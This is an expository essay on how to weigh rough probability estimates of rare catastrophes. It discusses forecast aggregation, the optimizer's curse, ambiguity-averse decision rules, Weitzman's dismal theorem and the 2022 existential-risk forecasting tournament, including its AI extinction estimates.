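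Other commenters on the essay object to the arithmetic mean. One reports that averaging log odds does far better on the questions they care about. Another points out that a single wild guess can dominate an arithmetic mean. Suppose nine people put a lottery ticket's chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth person says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. A third commenter simulated experts who observe the same developing evidence at different times. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities, because the experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme figures.

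The choice made a large difference in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The essay divides the route to catastrophe from an out-of-control AI into steps that must all happen, and estimates their probabilities from 42 people's answers. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, but the essay's headline figure, a geometric mean over many combinations of answers, is 1.6%. One low answer can make the whole product low, so low results are common. The essay is persuasive that most combinations give a low risk. But the expected loss also depends on the few high results, so 1.6% is the wrong number to multiply by the size of the catastrophe. The essay recommends spending more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and a wide spread is a good reason to do that.

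Much of this dispute disappears if we separate forming a belief from acting on it. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine estimates from experts who read the same evidence with different errors. Suppose a decision-maker uses one to arrive at 1 in 3,200 but still thinks the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. They should then calculate the expected loss using the mean of 1 in 320 and 1 in 32,000, which is about 1 in 630. They should use 1 in 3,200 only if they have no such doubt. The lottery example is also less of a problem than it looks, because people know roughly how many tickets there are and would not give the tenth guess equal weight.

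### Discounting rough estimates

Equal weights are hard to defend if the estimates are little more than guesses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate should barely change what a person already believes. He was objecting to donors who calculated the good a charity would do from a chain of guesses and gave to the charity with the highest total.

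He starts with restaurants, where most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than three averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and a beer with a hundred scores 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence about a particular beer.

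For estimates that don't come with a number of reviews, Karnofsky uses bell curves. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let x be an estimate whose error has standard deviation e. The combined estimate is

(e² m + s² x) / (e² + s²)

With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 10, the combined figure is 5 if the estimate's error has the same standard deviation as the prior, and 0.1 if the error is ten times larger. Karnofsky's formula shows that an unbiased estimate still needs adjusting, because it can be much less informative than the prior. The donors he criticised had said that their estimates needed no adjustment because they were as likely to be too low as too high.

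Karnofsky also worried that if donors simply reward the highest estimate, charities would gain by announcing impressive goals and disclosing nothing that might lower their estimates. Donors would also have little reason to investigate the claims that excited them most.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who had co-founded the rival evaluator Giving What We Can, replied under the post that people should still choose the option with the highest expected value, as long as they include the prior when they calculate it. He added that this adjustment should raise an estimate that starts below the average. A prior therefore doesn't have to start with a low probability, as a sceptical one does.

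Selection is another reason to discount high estimates. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable, and usually both contribute. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. Smith and Winkler's remedy, like Karnofsky's, is to combine each estimate with a prior, although the website Coverage Critic (2019) notes that Karnofsky didn't mention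 the curse directly.

The highest-rated option can still be a good choice despite the optimizer's curse. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), describing the problem as excessive optimism about the value of the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice. The curse causes trouble when a buyer compares an inflated estimate with a fixed price, as in a break-even calculation, or when some estimates are much noisier than others and so are more likely to come first by luck.

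### How large a discount?

Suppose the buyer in the example starts with a sceptical prior of 1 in a million, gives it 98% of the weight, and gives the other 2% to the 1-in-200 average. The result is

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 9,900. The measure would save an expected $5 million, half its cost, so the buyer refuses it. But at 96% the result would be just above 1 in 5,000, and the buyer should pay. The decision depends on whether the sceptic thinks there is a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-25 chance that the alarming estimates are right.

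Karnofsky's formula gives the prior 98% of the weight when the estimate's standard error is seven times the prior's standard deviation. To justify that weighting, the sceptic must know the typical size of such risks much more precisely than the forecasters know the size of this one. For beers, the average rating on the site provides that knowledge. For charities, Karnofsky admits that he can't say what the right prior is, because people can dispute the reference class. He prefers to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it. This is reasonable for a donor choosing between charities he has studied for years, but it leaves the sceptic's figure of 1 in a million with no better support than the estimates it overrides.

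A history of false alarms is weak evidence that such risks are negligible, unless it is very long, because a warning of a 1-in-200 risk will usually come to nothing even if it is correct. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that these warnings signal a 1-in-200 chance of disaster or a 1-in-a-million chance. If 50 unrelated warnings pass without a disaster, they should hardly lower their confidence in the higher figure, since there was a 78% chance of this happening even if that figure is right. It would take about 780 uneventful warnings to make them 98% confident in the lower one. Investigating the warnings would work much faster, for instance if it showed that the mechanism behind most of them was physically impossible.

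The optimizer's curse can justify a large discount, but the size depends on how the risk came to the buyer's attention. Suppose a foundation surveys ten equally likely risks, and its estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will be too high by a factor of about 35 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Correcting for this turns 1 in 200 into 1 in 7,000, which is enough to reverse the decision. The foundation needs a smaller discount if the risks really differ a lot. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulation figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A dam owner who asks about the dam because they own it has not selected the most alarming of ten risks, so this argument gives them no reason for a discount unless they picked the most alarming of several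 consultants.

### When the reassuring calculation may be wrong

Errors in very low estimates have the opposite effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

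The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at about one in a billion. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

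Flaws this common are plausible. Ord and his co-authors cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws can also survive in physics, even when a mistake could be dangerous. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

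The main example is the particle collider. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole, or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, put the chance of the second disaster below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The argument for that limit had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported limit.

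The argument that the collider was safe was based partly on the fact that the Earth has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this reasoning. Observers would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed, because nobody would be left on the others. The collider had already been running for five years when they corrected the flaw.

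For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the formula shows what a person would have to believe to call the risk acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 650. Ord and colleagues said that nobody had a good basis for such a figure. They called for more analysis but did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

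Physicists had put the risk far lower. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), none had published odds for a black-hole disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main LHC safety study, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That figure must assume the physics is right, because no one could be confident of making fewer than one mistake in 10⁴⁰ arguments.

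The weak point in applying the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Most errors in a proof of safety don't create a danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the earlier collider argument, the new limit was below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original. This is only one case, but it shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't have to mean the risk is higher. Someone who thinks a planet-destroying black hole was extremely unlikely before any analysis can reasonably put P(X | not A) far below 1 in 650. Having several independent arguments also makes it less likely that the whole case for safety fails. The LHC study argued that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 1-in-100 chance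 of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million.

Karnofsky and Ord argued about this method in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Ord and his co-authors had applied it to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the figure is one in a million makes the average about one in 10 million. Karnofsky objected that a 90% discount looks cautious but may be far too small, because it isn't based on the strength of the prior. Ord replied that bell curves, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, don't suit such cases.

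Ord is right to divide the probability between a sound argument and a flawed one, because the collider either can make a dangerous black hole or can't. Karnofsky is right that the weights need a basis, and the same applies to the sceptic in the example. The sceptic's estimate of 1 in a million is reassuring, but it may also be wrong. If the chance that it was badly wrong were only 1 in 100, the sceptic could refuse to buy the measure. If the estimate is a hunch from a disputed reference class, a 1-in-25 chance that it is badly wrong seems modest, and that is enough to justify buying the measure.

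### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The method fails when the possible loss is infinite. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should choose to believe. Belief requires a finite sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, so any probability above zero makes it worthwhile. But another god might punish the same belief forever. Both choices then have a chance of infinite reward and a chance of infinite loss, and expected value can't rank them. Likewise, an infinite loss would reduce the break-even probability to zero and so justify buying two measures that contradict each other.

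Pascal's mugging causes similar trouble with finite numbers. A stranger asks for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that the stranger will carry out the threat, and would pay $10 to save one person for certain. The victim should then pay if the stranger threatens more than 10²⁰ people. The stranger can always name a larger number, so he can always get the $10 unless the victim's probability falls at least as fast as the number grows.

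In Karnofsky's model it does. He gives the value of a person's actions a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The stranger claims that paying is worth X, and the claim is so rough that its error is also about X. The combined estimate is

X / (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Larger threats therefore deserve less attention. The result fits common sense, but it comes from the bell curve, which makes enormous effects almost impossible from the start. A prior that allowed more room for enormous effects might not stop the stranger. Ord considered the mugging another case where the bell curve was the wrong shape.

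Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. The same reply works against a stranger with no evidence of magic powers, who might be as likely to harm people if paid as if refused. It doesn't work when a known mechanism makes one choice more dangerous than the other.

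A 1-in-200 chance of losing $100 billion is a different kind of problem, because the case for the $10 million measure doesn't depend on an astronomical number. The measure would still break even if the loss were only $4 billion. The probability is also large enough for such events to be seen. Among 200 unrelated risks, each with this probability, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, so if a government faces many such risks, its average losses will approach the expected figure. Nobody could face enough 1-in-10²⁰ threats for that to happen. Price likewise thinks the mugging objection has little relevance to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are very far from tiny.

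The collider is closer to Pascal's mugging than the example is. Almost all of its estimated risk comes from the chance of an unknown mistake, and that risk matters only because the loss would be the whole Earth. There is no agreed probability below which a risk is too small to count, and people who accept expected value for ordinary risks disagree about cases like this one. The buyer in the example doesn't need to settle that disagreement. If 1 in 200 is too high, it must be because the estimates behind it are bad or the prior against them is strong.

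## The case for guarding against the worst when probabilities are unknown

Narayanan and Kapoor would ignore a weak estimate of a risk, and Karnofsky would discount it. Some decision theorists think a weak estimate can be a reason to spend more, because the true risk may be much worse than the best guess. They think Ellsberg's subjects were reasonable to prefer known odds, and have built rules for acting on that preference.

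### The maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in 1989, suggest that a person with too little information to settle on one probability holds a set of them. The person works out each option's expected result under the least favourable probability in the set, and picks the option for which that result is best. If C is the set, u measures how good an outcome is, and E_P is an average calculated with the probability P, the value of an option f is

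V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Suppose someone thinks the chance of drawing red from an urn with an undisclosed mix of red and black balls is between 40% and 60%. A bet that pays $100 on red is then worth $40 at worst, and so is the same bet on black. Either bet is worth $50 with an urn known to be half red and half black, so a person who judges bets by their worst case prefers the known urn for both colours, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

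To allow such choices, Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the usual axioms. In standard theory, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with any third option. They require this only when the third option is equally good whatever happens. They also require a mixture of two equally attractive options to be at least as attractive as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so the coin removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people who obey these two conditions, and three more routine ones, choose exactly as the formula describes.

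In the running example, the least favourable estimate of the chance of a $100 billion loss is 1 in 100, whether or not the buyer pays for the measure. At that estimate, doing nothing has an expected loss of $1 billion. The measure halves the expected loss to $500 million, and its $10 million price brings the total to $510 million. A buyer following the maxmin rule would therefore buy it, as they would at any price below $500 million.

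*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the maxmin rule with a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. At a price of $400,000, the measure passes the stricter test. Between $500,000 and $500 million, buying is better under some of the estimates and worse under others, so the test doesn't rank the two options. Under the maxmin rule, buying is the better choice at every price in that range.

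The rule relies on a single estimate, the highest in the set. If one more expert put the chance at 1 in 10 and the buyer added that figure to the set, the most the buyer would pay would rise from $500 million to $5 billion, even if the buyer thought the expert was probably wrong. Under the rule, a buyer can't give an estimate less weight for being less trustworthy, only include it or leave it out, and the sceptic and the pessimist will disagree about which to include.

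### Giving bad cases extra weight

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the buyer give each estimate a weight and still be cautious. Their formula is

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

For each possible probability π, the buyer calculates the option's expected result and uses the function φ to turn it into a score. The buyer then averages the scores, using weights μ that show how plausible each π seems. If φ is a straight line, this leads to the same choices as ordinary expected value. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as results improve, bad expected results lower the average more than equally good ones raise it.

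One version that Klibanoff and colleagues derive is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means stronger aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the buyer gives equal weight to probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and measures results in millions of dollars.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Doing nothing is as bad as a certain loss of | Most the buyer would pay for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $501 million | $250 million |
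| α = 0.001 | $620 million | $339 million |
| α = 0.005 | $863 million | $486 million |
| Maxmin rule | $1 billion | $500 million |

The maxmin rule is the extreme case, in which aversion to ambiguity is infinite. For buyers with finite aversion, the plausibility of the high estimate still matters. To justify buying at $10 million, a buyer with an α of 0.005 needs to give that estimate a weight of only about 0.04%, compared with 2% for a neutral buyer.

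Klibanoff and colleagues think the maxmin rule mixes up a person's information with their caution. A large set C may mean that the person knows little, or knows a fair amount but is very cautious. Their smooth model separates the two, using μ to describe the information and φ to describe the caution. Epstein (2010) disputes this separation in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, using a thought experiment in the style of Ellsberg's.

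A Bayesian would object that anyone who can state the weights μ already has a single probability, the weighted mean, and should use it. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a 20% guess that one expert is the best informed is based on much less information than a 20% chance in a lottery, so a person may reasonably treat the guess more carefully. Many people feel this way, but that doesn't show that the extra care leads to better results. Over many independent decisions, a buyer who pays more than the expected saving should expect to end up poorer.

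### Information that seems harmful

Cautious rules also have trouble with learning. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball from the undisclosed urn is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. If q is the chance of red, the chance of winning is

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

The unknown mix cancels out, so the ticket is worth $50 under every probability in the set. Its owner would turn down an offer of $45.

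Now suppose the owner sees the coin before answering. The ticket becomes a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails, and either bet is worth $40 under the maxmin rule. The owner therefore sells for $45 either way, despite having planned to keep the ticket. An owner who foresees this would pay up to $5 not to see the coin. The smooth model has a milder form of the same problem, because with a concave φ the ticket is worth between $40 and $50 once the coin has landed. Someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to pay to avoid such information.

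The owner could promise to stick to the original plan, but would then have to turn down an offer that the rule now recommends accepting. Another repair is to widen the set C to allow that the urn's mix might depend on how the coin lands. The ticket is then worth $40 from the start, and the owner never changes their mind. However, the owner must then doubt their own knowledge that the coin has no effect on the urn.

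The maxmin rule can also lead a buyer to place no value on useful research. Suppose a study would reveal the exact risk before the buyer has to decide about the $10 million measure. If the risk turned out to be 1 in 100,000, the buyer would save the $10 million. But under the rule, only the case in which the risk is 1 in 100 counts, and in that case the buyer purchases the measure with or without the study. The worst-case figure stays at $510 million, so a buyer following the rule would pay nothing for the study. A neutral buyer who gave the two estimates equal weight would pay up to $4.75 million for it.

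### When the remedy may also be dangerous

The example so far assumes that the measure is harmless. Suppose instead that it has an unknown chance, possibly as high as 1 in 100, of causing a $100 billion loss. This adds $1 billion of expected loss to the worst case for buying the measure.

| Option | Worst-case expected loss, harmless measure | Worst-case expected loss, measure that may cause an equal loss |
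|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Buy the measure | $510 million | $1.51 billion |

A buyer following the maxmin rule now rejects the measure, and would do so even if the highest plausible chance of its causing the loss were only 1 in 200. A Bayesian might think there is a 5% chance that the 1-in-100 figure is right, and that the measure is safe if it is wrong. The possible side effect then adds $50 million to the measure's expected cost, and the buyer who gives equal weight to the two estimates of the original risk still saves an expected $250 million. The maxmin buyer cannot take into account that the side effect is unlikely.

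The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require governments to prevent anything that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. He argues that such a principle forbids every option, including the precaution. For example, strict testing of new drugs protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait. In the table, both options could end in a $100 billion loss, so a ban on options with that risk would rule out both. The maxmin rule avoids this deadlock by comparing the options. But it shares the weakness Sunstein identified, since anyone who can suggest a frightening side effect can reverse its result.

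People who apply the strong principle without noticing the deadlock are usually looking at only one of the dangers. Sunstein offers a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability regulators cannot reliably estimate. He thinks regulators should pay for extra protection against them, much as people buy insurance, while still considering its costs and the dangers it creates. This version stops minor side effects from blocking protection against a disaster. It helps less when the remedy could also be a disaster, as in the table, because regulators then have to judge which disaster is more likely.

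The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits the rule in another way. He starts from John Rawls's conditions for using maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. Those conditions are that decision-makers have little reliable information about the probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count.

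These conditions justify fewer precautions than they seem to. The $10 million measure only halves the chance of the loss, so the worst outcome after buying it is losing the $10 million on top of the $100 billion. Maximin therefore rules it out. The conditions support a measure that removes the danger entirely, if the buyer can easily afford it and could not survive the loss. They would rarely support banning a valuable technology, because people care about the gains they would give up.

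Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is the best protection against invented side effects. If nobody can describe how the measure would cause a $100 billion loss, the buyer can leave that outcome out. But calling an outcome unrealistic is a rough judgement that its probability is very low, so the requirement brings back some of the reasoning about probability that the rule was meant to avoid. That judgement still needs much less evidence than choosing between probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

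### Harms that would end everything

Some writers on extinction think that when a harm would destroy everything of value, even a vague possibility of it deserves attention. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, accepts that such an "ultimate harm" gives people strong reasons to find out how likely it is and what they could do about it. But he asks when they could stop, since no other project seems as important as preventing the end of everything. Each new scenario could absorb all the money and time available, as a black hole absorbs matter, and spending everything on the first one people think of would leave nothing for the others.

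Olle Häggström, who writes about such risks, replied to an earlier version of this argument that he and others wanted only a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe answers that they still have to explain why their reasons for acting don't call for much more. He also opposes ignoring risks below some minimum probability, because any such threshold seems arbitrary.

He suggests two limits of his own. One is to look for an option that is good enough, such as studying a new agricultural technology for a fair amount of time and then deciding. Cheaper options would be irresponsible, while further delay would be much harder to justify. He admits nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough. The other limit, which he finds slightly more promising, is to decide in advance when a project will end. He thinks people are reluctant to start open-ended projects and to abandon them once started,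 so a stated end point makes starting and stopping easier.

A fixed end point is sensible for research, where a moderate budget can buy information about several dangers, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be. Munthe accepts some arbitrariness here because he wants a limit that people will follow and that works reasonably well.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly cautious conclusion without any special rule for ambiguity. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he keeps the standard method of averaging over outcomes and proves what he calls the dismal theorem, which shows that limited data can make the average loss grow without bound.

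Let consumption today be 1, let C be consumption in about two centuries after any damage from climate change, and let Y be the natural logarithm of C. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Weitzman assumes that its value is proportional to

C^(−η) = e^(−ηY)

where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. With η at 2, the figure he uses for illustration, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable when consumption halves.

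If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean and spread, the expected value of an extra future unit is finite. The unit becomes enormously valuable when Y is extremely low, but the probability of such a low Y falls faster than the unit's value rises.

In practice, people don't know the spread and must infer it from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman assumes they start with a belief that large spreads are unlikely but possible, and a number k measures the strength of that belief. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has fat tails, which make extreme outcomes much more likely. With ten observations and the usual uninformative starting belief, an outcome at least five standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million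 if the spread were known.

Far out in the tail, the probability density falls roughly in proportion to

|Y|^(−(n + k))

while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. With ten observations, moving from Y = −4 to Y = −8 makes the density about 2,000 times smaller but the value of a unit about 3,000 times larger. Still further out, the gap widens without limit. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, and for η above 1 so is the expected loss of welfare. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them changes this result.

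Infinity comes from letting consumption fall all the way to zero, so Weitzman sets a floor, D, below which civilisation ends. He derives it from λ, a figure like the value of a statistical life, which expresses how much consumption a society would give up to reduce the chance of its own end. With η at 2,

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

The expected value is now finite, but it grows without limit as λ grows, and nobody knows what λ should be for a whole civilisation. Weitzman calculates that if λ is 1,000, a society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe. If λ is 100, which is roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, the same formula gives about 33%.

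Weitzman calls this a generalised precautionary principle. He objects to the argument that when probabilities are "small and imprecise, then they should be set precisely to 0". He argues that vaguer probabilities make the danger more serious if the extreme losses have no clear limit.

For climate change, he averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They implied about a 5% chance of more than 7°C. After adding the gases that thawing soils might release, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and admitted that these figures were extremely crude. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since lowered the upper end of its range for carbon dioxide alone, and in 2021 put the chance of more than 5°C at about 5%.

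Weitzman doesn't think every frightening possibility deserves the same treatment. He worries less about genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, which is some reason to expect that artificial ones won't take over in the wild. He also says that remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) may have fat tails of their own. His theorem therefore has the same difficulty as the maxmin rule when the remedy is dangerous. He recommends more research on the extremes, including on geoengineering for emergencies, but doesn't claim to know how much society should spend on cutting emissions.

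### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's kind of utility function, they should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

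The tail must also be fat enough. In a simplified model, Nordhaus makes the density of very low consumption proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail and isn't the k in Weitzman's formula. With α for risk aversion, expected utility is finite if

k + 2 − α > 0

When k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. When k is 1 and α is 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. Both distributions have fat tails, so a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus also thought that ancient climates set a high but secure limit on warming, and he found that the tail of past collapses in consumption was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

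His most useful objection for anyone deciding what to buy is that the theorem does not model policies, so an infinite expected loss does not show what a particular measure would achieve. For example, if nothing could stop the largest asteroids from destroying the Earth, they should not affect the budget for deflecting smaller ones.

Weitzman replied to the 2009 paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that he cared more about the basic ideas than their mathematical form, and he repeated this in a later symposium (Weitzman 2011). He pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so if the function gives absurd answers at the extremes, those models are also unreliable there. Economists had fitted their formulas for climate damage to small amounts of warming, and formulas that agree at 2 or 3°C can give very different losses at 10°C.

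Nordhaus's conditions are a good answer to the claim that expected losses are infinite, but they don't remove Weitzman's concern about how rare an event must be before analysts leave it out. Nordhaus distinguishes strong tail dominance, where the best policy keeps changing as analysts include rarer events, from weak tail dominance, where the policy eventually stops changing but rare events still have a large effect on it. If a city keeps buildings 100 metres from a fault after considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, it should check whether that distance changes when it includes those that happen once in 1,000 or 10,000 years.

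The running example has weak tail dominance. Its loss can't exceed $100 billion, so the dismal theorem doesn't apply. But the buyer who spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude had a mean probability of 1 in 690, which gave an expected saving of $72 million. If that buyer dismisses probabilities above 1 in 1,000 as too speculative and spreads the belief over the rest, the mean drops to about 1 in 4,700 and the expected saving to less than $11 million, barely more than the measure's price.

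## Whether rough forecasts of rare events carry information

People who would ignore a rough forecast and people who would act on it disagree first about whether it contains any information. If forecasts are informative, events given higher probabilities should at least happen more often than events given lower ones. If experts' forecasts of rare events fail this test, the buyer in the earlier example has no reason to look at them. If they pass, the buyer can give them some weight but still has to decide how much. Researchers can check forecasts of ordinary events against what happened, but for catastrophes they have to rely on indirect evidence, much of it from a single tournament.

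### The 2022 tournament

The AI forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor cite came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions that resolve within about two years. According to the 2023 report *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally argued in mixed groups before forecasting again. They could earn money by giving persuasive reasons and by predicting what other participants would forecast.

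The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the AI figures are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor cited.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, median | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause, median | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI, median | 3% | 0.38% |
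| Human extinction from AI, middle half of answers | 0.25% to 12% | Near zero to 1% |

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

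For a follow-up study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is, rather than a judgment about the particular hazard. But the pattern could also be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has good reason to worry about all three.

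The experts were also an unusual sample, so their median forecast is a poor guide to what the average AI researcher or virologist believes. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### How the wording changes the number

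The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. It later asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 100, while odds make them think of lotteries. The second version both changed the format and added examples, so the results don't show how much each change contributed, but at least one of the medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude.

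This comes close to showing that the general public's numbers carry no information. Its implications for the tournament are less clear. An Institute employee, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter a great deal. Even a tenfold change in their estimates would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates for AI.

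People can also overestimate a risk because they are wary of seeming overconfident. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower. Forecasters can underestimate a chance by treating related events as independent. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had to survive six stages and multiplying a 50% chance for each. A candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so the true chance was higher.

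### What happened to the short-run questions

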